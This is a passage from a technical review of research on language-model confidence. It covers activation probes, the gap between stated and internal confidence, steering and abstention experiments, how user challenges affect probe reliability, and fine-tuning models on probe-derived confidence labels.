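The paper concludes that the signal is diagnostic but not causal, meaning that it indicates how well the reasoning is going but cannot be used to redirect it. The practical part of this conclusion is well supported, since none of the methods reliably repaired errors and the probe was a worse guide than a simple vote.

The evidence that the signal has a causal role is weaker. An activation from another solution carries that solution's wording and intermediate results along with any error signal, so blending it into a different text could ruin the output even if the error signal has no causal role. Choosing and revising solutions don't alter the signal. Only steering and subtraction do, and their results were mixed.

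The paper does not discuss the largest gain, from 0.33 to 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 7B accuracies in the patching test are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the test had only 15 problems and that the gain is only two more problems solved. This could easily be chance, but the experiment is too small to rule out a real effect.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu et al., 2026) reports a similar failure in medicine. A linear classifier on layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B separated hazardous from harmless cases written by physicians with an AUROC of 0.982. But the model's written responses identified only 45.1% of the hazards, and interventions on the model's internal workings could not correct these errors.

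The researchers describe the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. This figure subtracts a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of measure. A fair comparison would set the classifier's threshold to match the model's false-alarm rate, then compare the share of hazards each one catches. The classifier also detects whether a case contains a hazard, not whether a particular answer is correct. Still, an AUROC of 0.982 indicates that the activations contained much of the information needed to flag the hazards, and that the model often failed to use it.

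A hospital could benefit from the classifier without repairing the model, by using a program that raises an alarm whenever the classifier's score is high, whatever the model wrote. The signals in the experiments on mathematics and factual questions could be used in a similar way, because a signal that can't improve an answer can still help a user decide when to reject it.

### Transfer to other datasets

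Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both found that probes trained on trivia work fairly well on other short factual questions. The variety of trivia probably helps. The directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on narrow datasets, such as Olympic medals, often failed on other datasets and were mostly at right angles to each other. These probes may have learned cues particular to one dataset, such as which sports or decades the model tends to answer correctly about. Their probes transferred well across the most pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model they tested.

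The results on mathematics conflict. The question-only probe was close to chance on GSM8K, but Xi and colleagues' trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.864 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Timing may explain the difference. Xi and colleagues' probe reads the activation after Qwen3-14B has finished reasoning, when the model has either reached an answer smoothly or struggled to find one. The question-only probe has to predict which will happen from the question alone. However, the two studies also used different models and problems, so comparing them can't show that timing is the cause.

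Even on MATH-500, only the ranking transferred. The probe's ECE was 0.398 because its confidence was far too low for a model that got 94% of the scored answers right. On EntityQuestions, the same probe's confidence had adjusted almost perfectly to a large drop in accuracy. A developer can't tell in advance whether the probe will stay calibrated on a new dataset.

On four benchmarks it had not trained on, CORAL improved accuracy by an average of 14% in relative terms, or about 7.6 percentage points. The large gains came from ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. The standard templates score both by the wording of the answers, as they do for RACE, which was in the training data. The probe may therefore have transferred a correction for the flaws of that scoring method as much as a general signal of correctness.

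### When a user challenges the answer

All these probes dealt with a model's first answer. If the user replies, the activations then reflect the reply as well. Tran fitted a probe to first answers and applied it, unchanged, to the model's answer after a user's follow-up message.

In one test, the user told Qwen2.5-7B that its answer to a trivia question was wrong and suggested a plausible but incorrect alternative. Accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The next table shows how four confidence measures performed on 195 questions that were not in the probe's training data.

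| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Fixed probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

The probe indicated correctness well at first, but poorly after a single message. To find out why, Tran looked at how its confidence changed for different kinds of answers. When the user just asked the model to answer again, confidence rose by 0.32 on held-out questions that the model got wrong both times. In a separate analysis, confidence also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. Tran interprets this to mean that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer, which on a first answer happens to correlate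 with being right.

This pattern appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when Tran scored the questions the probe had trained on. On held-out questions, it appeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

In the conversations, Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of 200 trivia questions wrong at first. Asking it to answer again corrected none of these errors, while telling it the correct answer corrected 65. If the model had hidden knowledge of the right answers, asking again did not bring it out.

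P(True) was the only measure in the table that kept both its ranking and its calibration after the challenge. It queries the model about its current answer, while the fixed probe depends on patterns from before the user objected.

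## Why a model's stated confidence differs from its internal signal

A model that writes "90%" generates those tokens from the same kind of activations that a probe reads. Yet the written number is usually too high, and it often separates right answers from wrong ones less well than a probe does. The model may have a good estimate of its own accuracy but fail to report it, or the written number may measure something other than accuracy. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how the model produces the number.

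### From the answer to the rating

Kumaran and colleagues compared two accounts of how a model arrives at its stated confidence. It might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer, or it might evaluate the answer as it processes it, store the result, and retrieve it later. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence class such as "almost certain".

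The two tokens that turned out to matter are the line break right after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the line break cannot depend on the later request for a rating. If that activation affects the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before the request.

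The researchers tested this with activation patching, which requires three runs of the model. In the first run, they save the activations from a normal input. In the second, they corrupt the input so that the output changes. In the third, they use the corrupted input again but copy in one saved activation at a single token and layer. If the original output returns, that activation was enough to produce it.

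The researchers corrupted the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from 100 other questions. On questions where Gemma had been highly confident, its confidence rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the activation at the line break brought back part of the original rating, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the activation at the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring the token just after the line break had no effect.

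To test whether the line break stores how good the answer was or only what it was, the researchers moved its activation from one question to another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had no such effect.

They then traced how information about confidence reaches the rating by stopping chosen tokens from drawing on others, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When the final colon could not draw on the question or answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. When the colon could not draw on the line break, about 21% changed. At earlier layers, stopping the line break from drawing on the answer changed about 20%. Information about confidence therefore passes from the answer to the line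 break and then to the colon. But each intervention left most ratings unchanged, so there are probably other routes too. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no measurable effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between.

The stored evaluation is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. The rating also didn't change when the researchers altered the activation that produces the answer's first token. Even so, the ratings separated correct from incorrect answers less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

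The line break played a similar role in Qwen2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, replacing the line break's activation with an average had no clear effect, apparently because the written reasoning carried the same information.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a model evaluates its answers without being asked, it might also use those evaluations to guide its behavior. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases.

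1. Models answered 1,000 four-option questions adapted from SimpleQA, with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and separately asked each model to rate its answer.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B while it chose between answering and abstaining.
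4. They told the models to abstain below a given level of confidence, and varied that level from 0 to 100%.

In the second phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% on the full set. Its token-based confidence from the first phase predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when that confidence was 77%.

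To build the steering vector, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions where it did so only weakly. Subtracting this vector as the model ran raised abstention from about 28% to 66.5%, and adding it lowered abstention to 7.0%.

At the cautious extreme, 59.2% of Gemma's answers were correct, compared with 53.7% at the confident extreme. Moving from the cautious extreme to the confident one added about 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. Changing this signal therefore greatly changed how often Gemma answered, but the answers it withheld when cautious were only slightly less accurate than the ones it gave.

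The experiment is weaker evidence that confidence in being right drives abstention. The researchers built the vector from the gap between the probabilities of answering and abstaining. Those same probabilities decide whether the model abstains, so steering with the vector might act directly on the choice. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to answering, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the decision they want to explain.

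Stated confidence offers a separate test because the models gave it before they had the option to abstain. The table compares stated confidence with token-based confidence. "Fit" is pseudo-R², which measures how much a regression improves on one with no predictors. Every regression includes controls such as question difficulty.

| Model | Correctness AUROC, token-based | Correctness AUROC, stated | Abstention fit, token-based | Abstention fit, stated | Abstention fit, both |
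|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it predicted abstention about as well as token-based confidence did, and combining the two predicted abstention better than either alone. In Gemma, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 for predicting whether the model would abstain and 0.53 for predicting whether it was right.

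A probe on Gemma's activation just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. Adding one kind of confidence to the activation barely improved predictions of the other. Both seem to be partial summaries of one internal state, which may explain why stated confidence differs from the internal signal. That state also influences the choice to abstain.

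That state held little information about correctness. A probe trained to predict correctness from it reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what the probe found beyond the two confidence measures did not help predict abstention. On these questions, Gemma's rating reflected how ready the model was to commit to an answer, which had little to do with whether the answer was right. The model doesn't seem to have had a good internal estimate that the rating failed to reflect.

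In the fourth phase, all four models abstained more often as the required confidence rose, but not at the right thresholds. If a model's token-based confidence is 80%, it should follow the instruction by answering at any threshold below 80%. At that confidence, GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at about 54%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

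*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) makes the most detailed case that models hold accurate information about themselves but fail to report it. Its experiments mainly use the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Researchers had each model solve each problem 50 times and used the share of right answers as its accuracy on that problem. They then trained a linear probe to predict this accuracy from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. At its best layer, the probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions.

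A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chance of solving a problem, but not to solve it. This probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy separately from the information it uses to produce its rating.

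A low cosine is weak evidence for this by itself. Suppose an activation had just two numbers, which were nearly always equal. A probe with weights (1, 0) would read the first number and a probe with weights (0, 1) would read the second, so their outputs would nearly always match even though the cosine between them is zero. Random directions are also usually close to perpendicular when vectors have many dimensions. In a Qwen2.5-7B activation, which has 3,584 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

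Because comparing two single directions can mislead, Miao and Ungar also tested sets of directions. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then removed one set at a time from the activations. Without the accuracy directions, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. Without the stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Neither set explained more than 5.6% of the variation in the other quantity.

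This is much better evidence that the two signals differ. In these tests, though, the accuracy directions uniquely explained only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy, so the signal was weaker than the headline correlation suggests. The separation also does little to explain the mismatch, because if a model's ratings have little to do with its accuracy, probes trained to predict the two will rely on different information.

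### Rating and solving in one prompt

The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions changed when a single prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem. For this test, Miao and Ungar defined the directions differently. They calculated the confidence direction by subtracting the average activation on problems with low confidence ratings from the average on problems with high ratings. They calculated the accuracy direction the same way, using problems with low and high accuracy.

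The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26, at layer 21, when Qwen2.5-7B only had to give a rating. It fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, with the combined prompt. A negative cosine means that activations typical of high ratings resembled those typical of low accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". They suggest that the model treats the effort of working on a hard problem as a sign that it is doing well.

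The experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the paper uses activations from the end of the prompt, so the model had not yet written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. The change more likely comes from the different instructions, or from the model preparing for a different task. The +0.26 result also shows that whether the two directions are nearly orthogonal depends on how the researchers define them.

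### Steering the rating to match the probe

Miao and Ungar then used steering to make the model's rating agree with the probe. They asked for ratings with 11 versions of the prompt, ranging from instructions to be extremely uncertain to a plain request. For each question, they subtracted the average activation behind ratings below 25% from the average behind ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences over all questions. While the model generates a rating, they change each activation to

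h′ = h + αv

where v is this average difference, rescaled to the typical length of an activation, and α sets the strength.

On competition problems from MATH, Mistral's average rating rose from 23% at α = −0.75 to 65% without steering and 99% at α = 0.75. A vector built from MATH problems also changed ratings on other subjects. Over the same range, it moved Llama's average rating on MMLU from 4% to 76%, but Qwen's only from 58% to 69%.

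These interventions are large. At α = 0.75 the added vector is three-quarters as long as a typical activation, whereas the vectors in the abstention study were at most 6% as long. The high and low ratings also came from prompts with different instructions, so the vector may represent compliance with a request to sound confident or cautious. Such a vector would be enough to control the stated rating, so controlling the rating doesn't show that the vector contains the model's own assessment.

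The complete method has two stages. First, the accuracy probe reads the activation for a problem, and isotonic regression turns the probe's output into a target confidence. Second, a table compiled from validation problems gives the steering strength that produces this target on average. For example, Mistral's average rating on MATH was 57% at α = −0.25, so a problem with a target of 57% would get a strength of about −0.25. The model rates the problem 50 times with this steering, in a separate pass from solving it, and the average becomes its confidence.

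The table gives ECE on MATH. SteerConf is an earlier method that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

| Model | Token probability | SteerConf | Stated confidence | After two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.684 | 0.463 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 | 0.243 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.195 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The paper describes this as a four- to sevenfold improvement over stated confidence, but in its figures the improvement ranges from 3.4-fold for Qwen to 10.6-fold for Mistral.

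Steering's contribution is less clear. The first stage already produces a recalibrated estimate from the probe, which the program could show to the user. The second stage makes the model state that estimate, with some added error. The paper does not report the ECE of the probe's own output, or of stated confidence after ordinary recalibration. Either might match the steered ratings with much less computation. The paper also gives no AUROC, and a low ECE alone could come from ratings near the base rate.

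The Brier scores fall sharply, from 0.159 to 0.021 for Mistral, but they compare confidence with the share of right answers on each problem. A confidence of 0.5 on a problem that the model solves half the time adds nothing to this score, though it would add 0.25 to an ordinary Brier score.

The method also has practical limits. Miao and Ungar tested it on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on questions with checkable answers. Generating 50 ratings takes less compute than generating 50 solutions, because each rating is only a few tokens long, but it still adds delay. The rating also applies to the problem rather than to any particular solution.

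### Forecasts with the right order and the wrong scale

In the cases so far, stated confidence was less informative about correctness than other signals, but in one forecasting study it was just as informative. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. A typical question is which court will hold a defendant's first hearing. Most prompts include several news articles, and all say that a Brier score will determine the model's reward.

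The researchers trained a probe on activations from the model's written reasoning. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, so stated confidence ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did, and only its scale was wrong. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. Recalibrating stated confidence on held-out forecasts could probably correct much of this without a probe, though the researchers did not test that here.

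Probes that read activations were not always well calibrated either. Those that combined the tokens differently ranked forecasts well but were overconfident. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the chosen probe's ECE rose to 0.140. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178, and its AUROC fell to 0.587.

Two general-purpose models had a larger gap. For GLM-4.7-Flash, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.669 and an ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.768 and 0.054 for a probe. For GLM-4.5-Air, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.691 and an ECE of 0.255, compared with 0.783 and 0.102 for a probe. Some of the reasoning texts contained the answer or a probability, which could have helped the probe. Without those texts, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but only 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which is within the range of chance. Only the GLM-4.5-Air result is clear evidence that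 the probe ranked answers using information missing from the stated confidence.

The researchers also tested how much reasoning affects a forecast. They gave the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning section, which forced it to answer immediately. Its average confidence in each question hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two conditions on the main test set. Its immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the questions. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and led to the same wrong answer in 72%.

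So most of the forecast has formed before the model starts to reason. This is consistent with the finding that models evaluate an answer just after writing it, because in both conditions the forecaster gave its answer before its probability and could have made the same evaluation.

Stated confidence tracks how hard a question is, which is different from whether more reasoning would help. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier to skip the reasoning when the model's immediate answers were concentrated on one candidate. This saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. A version that used stated confidence instead worked less well.

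A further experiment suggests that stated confidence is related to the internal information that the probe reads. In 1,792 cases, the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one. The probe's output and the stated probability moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their changes had a rank correlation of 0.57. The written reasoning was a poorer guide to changes in the stated probability. In 107 of the 460 cases where removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05, the reasoning text changed no more than it would have by chance.

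### How the prompt changes the rating

If a model's stated confidence reflects an internal estimate, it should not depend much on how someone asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, using factual and mathematical questions and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass earned 0.

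The rank correlations between the formats were far below 0.60, the minimum set before the experiment for treating the formats as measures of the same thing.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The models stated a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 2/3, so the models should have answered all of these questions, but they passed on 26.8% of them.

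The correlations probably exaggerate the instability. Correlations can be weak when nearly all the numbers are above 90, because they vary so little, and when a measure has only two values, as the choice between answering and passing does. Larger models may also be more consistent. Still, a developer who used these models' numbers to decide when they should abstain would get very different results from one who used their labels.

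Larger models can also be sensitive to wording. In their abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues first gave Gemma 3 27B the same threshold instruction as GPT-4o. Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with a probe's predictions and found a rank correlation of just 0.086. The probe predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was right. Even these predictions may depend largely on the type of question. In nine of the 11 groups of factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the prompt did as well as the probe at the first layer where it became useful.

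On 842 questions with all the measures available, recalibrated stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.171 (lower is better), compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement among samples. Always reporting the overall accuracy of 28% would have scored 0.202, so stated confidence seems to carry some information. But the researchers recalibrated it separately for each model and set of questions, which by itself adds information about how hard each set is, and much of the improvement over 0.202 may come from that.

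### A failed report or a different measurement

Activations often contain information about accuracy that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. This partly supports Miao and Ungar's conclusion that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", but it doesn't show that the model has formed an estimate of its accuracy and failed to report it.

A probe learns from many labelled answers which activation patterns tend to accompany mistakes. The model has no such record of its past results when asked to rate its confidence. Similarly, a teacher who has marked a student's earlier tests can often predict which questions the student will get wrong, perhaps from the topic alone, while the student may not have made that prediction. The model's stated confidence can therefore differ from the probe's prediction without the model withholding anything.

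If a model's only problem is that it misreports its internal signal, its stated confidence should rank answers about as well as the probe does and change along with it, even if the numbers are too high. Eternis-Forecaster 8B fits this description. If stated confidence measures something else, rescaling it should not help much, and it might predict some other behaviour better than it predicts correctness. The four models in the abstention study fit this explanation, because their stated confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right but helped predict whether the model would give one.

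No experiment here directly tests the link between the accuracy direction and the model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar steered along the direction for stated confidence, which shows that this direction can control the rating. A better test would be to steer along the accuracy direction and see whether the rating changes. If it did, the model would already be using the accuracy information when it rates its confidence.

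For now, the most plausible view is that stated confidence is a real evaluation of the answer, but reflects the model's commitment to it as well as its chance of being right. How closely the two agree depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Where stated confidence leaves out information about correctness, recalibration can't add it, so it has to come from a probe that runs alongside the model or from further training.

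## Training a model to state its internal confidence

Users and outside developers can't run a probe on most commercial models, so they must rely on the confidence stated in the text. Steering can make the stated number match a probe's estimate, but it requires running the probe for every answer. Fine-tuning needs the probe only during training, when its scores serve as labels. The trained model then states a more accurate confidence without the probe.

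### Probe-guided self-distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. Xi and colleagues apply a method they call probe-guided self-distillation to Qwen3-14B, using a probe on the model's own activations as the teacher.

1. The model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, writing out its reasoning and a confidence from 1 to 100. A high sampling temperature makes the answers vary.
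2. The probe reads the activation just before each answer and scores the answer between 0 and 1.
3. For each question, a program goes through the 20 responses, starting with the one whose score is closest to the question's average. It skips responses whose reasoning gives several confidence numbers, or one that contradicts the final number.
4. The program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and after the answer. It changes nothing else.
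5. A second language model, Gemma 4 31B, rates from 1 to 5 how well the wording fits the new number. The first response rated 5 enters the training set.
6. The researchers fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of these responses, giving triple weight to the tokens of the final confidence.

One question asks which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York, but the right answer is Glasgow. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it wasn't completely sure and put its confidence at around 85%. The probe scored the answer at 0.665, so both confidence figures changed from 85 to 66. A response with an answer described as "definitely true" and a confidence of 35 would have failed the fifth step.

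The training example still has York as its answer, with a confidence label of 66, which is high for a wrong answer. Labels only have to be right on average, meaning that about two-thirds of the answers labelled 66 are correct. The student also trains on the reasoning that led to York, which could in principle have made the student less accurate.

### Effects on calibration and accuracy

The next table compares Qwen3-14B's original stated confidence with that of several students. The students differ only in the number written into their training examples. "Other datasets" is the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA, none of which appeared in training.

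| Source of confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Student, original numbers kept | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Student, measured accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Student, agreement among samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
| Student, probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
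| Student, average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.948 | 0.795 |

The student that kept the original numbers stayed almost as overconfident as the original model, so the improvement comes from the labels, not from fine-tuning itself. The student trained on probe labels came close to the probe's AUROC, but its ECE on the other datasets was nearly twice the probe's.

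The question-level variant gives every response to a question the average probe score of that question's 20 answers. This suits the probe, which is better at distinguishing between questions than at ranking answers to the same question. For Ministral-3-8B, the variant lowered ECE on the other datasets from 0.140 to 0.089, compared with 0.634 for the original model.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.9% on TriviaQA and from 25.8% to 27.9% on the other datasets. The gain came from starting with the base model, which recalled the right answer in its reasoning slightly more often. Better confidence was not the cause, because the student with the original numbers gained about as much. A student that started from the post-trained model had the same accuracy as the original and an ECE of 0.135 on the other datasets.

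The student still did poorly on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.113 and its Brier score of 0.105 was worse than the base-rate estimator's 0.07. It also inherited the probe's inability to detect firm misconceptions. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, its confidence averaged 0.69 when it chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options.

*ConfTuner* (2025) trains a model's final confidence without a probe, using a proper scoring rule and only whether each answer was right. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, the model had an ECE of 0.125 on the other datasets, slightly worse than the probe-trained students, but its AUROC of 0.815 and Brier score of 0.136 were the best of any trained model.

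ConfTuner's drawback was that its final confidence sometimes contradicted its reasoning. About 22% of its responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. One typical response gave "around 60%" in its reasoning and then 20 as its final number. For the student trained on probe scores, that share was 0.1%, because its training examples had the same number in both places. An application that reads only the final number might do better with ConfTuner, but a person reading the whole response would sometimes see two conflicting numbers.

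### Why probe scores taught better than measured accuracy

A student trained on measured accuracy had twice the ECE on new datasets of one trained on average probe scores, even though measured accuracy seems the more natural label. If a model answers a question correctly in 4 of 20 attempts, its confidence should be about 0.2. Measured accuracy was also the better estimate on Qwen3-14B's training questions. Over ten answers, it had a typical error of 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

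The two kinds of label differ in how they rank the training examples and in how their values are spread between 0 and 1. To separate these differences, Xi and colleagues trained one student on labels that ranked the examples by measured accuracy but took their values from the probe scores, and another on labels with the two sources swapped.

| Ranking from | Values from | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
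| Measured accuracy | Measured accuracy | 0.228 |
| Measured accuracy | Probe | 0.233 |
| Probe | Measured accuracy | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.113 |

The probe's ranking accounted for about 70% of the improvement. Nearly all of its benefit came from questions that the model almost never answered correctly. On these questions, students trained with the probe's ranking stated an average confidence of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for students trained with a ranking by measured accuracy.

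The researchers' explanation is that a student can learn only what its activations let it distinguish. Suppose two obscure questions produce similar activations, but the model happens to get one right and the other wrong. Labels based on measured accuracy would be very different, and the student could match them only by memorising each question, which doesn't help with new ones. The probe reads the same activations, so it gives both questions similar scores, and the student can learn a rule that applies to new questions.

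Two further results fit this account. Students trained on probe-ranked labels reproduced their training labels more closely than the student trained on measured accuracy did. On training questions that the model almost never got right, they missed their labels by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.27. The account also assumes that the base model represents questions much as the post-trained model does, because the probe read activations from one and the student's training started from the other. The ranking experiment covered only Qwen3-14B, so the account is plausible but not established.

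### Other uses of probe labels

*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) applies a similar idea to eight post-trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, whose stated confidence initially averaged 95% to 99%. It fine-tunes a small set of added weights, using probe scores as targets. In models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, stated confidence after training had 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. The average AUROC over several training runs was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

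These results concern ranking more than calibration. The reported ECE of 0.042 was measured after Platt scaling, a correction applied outside the model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a two-stage version of the training closed 66% of the gap to the probe, but only when a program read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written number, so a user who sees only text would not get that benefit. Xi and colleagues' student models need neither Platt scaling nor token probabilities, but nobody has tested their method above 14 billion parameters.

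*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* keeps the probe outside the model but estimates confidence before the model answers. A teacher probe scores confidence from activations recorded after the answer, and a second predictor learns to reproduce that score from activations recorded before it. Before generating an answer, a developer could use the predictor's estimate to decide whether to look something up or send the question to a stronger model. Waiting for the answer to estimate confidence costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much.

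The table gives AUROC, averaged over five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters.

| Subject | Probe before answering | Distilled predictor | Probe after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

The predictor recovers more than half of the gap in each row. The paper gives a figure of only 32% for mathematics, perhaps because it averages the share recovered over models. The predictor worked on new datasets within a subject but much less well across subjects. The paper reports that distillation with 25 examples beats an ordinary probe trained on 25 labelled answers, but this comparison favours distillation because the teacher had already been trained on the full set of labelled answers.

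### A failure caused by missing low-confidence examples

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered a test of confidence labels based on how often a model answered each question correctly. Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Each question's label ranged from 5% if no answers were correct to 95% if all ten were. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the plan limited training to the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct.

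Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy on new trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every question with a low label, so the model could fit its training data well by always stating 95% confidence.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled labels stayed at 0.501, so practice at writing percentages was not enough to raise AUROC. The model trained on the unshuffled labels used only two values, 5% and 95%, because 85% of the training questions had one of those labels. Answers it rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and those it rated 95% were right 77% of the time. Its accuracy was again about 7.5 points below the original model's.

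The paper describes the labels as self-consistency, meaning agreement among a model's answers, but they count correct answers, which requires an answer key. The ten-answer signal, with its reported AUROC of 0.999, therefore can't be computed for questions whose answers aren't already known. The result is better read as evidence that this small model nearly always got the same questions right and wrong from one attempt to the next.

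Xi and colleagues kept wrong answers in their training set and lost no accuracy, so the drop in accuracy here probably has another cause. Cacioli's examples may have taught the model new answers. Training only the confidence would be safer. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) does this by applying the training loss only to the confidence tokens, not to the reasoning or answer.

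### Reinforcement learning with a Brier term

The methods so far need a label for each training example. Reinforcement learning instead lets the model choose its own answer and confidence, then rewards good combinations. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which uses the reward

R = y − (q − y)²

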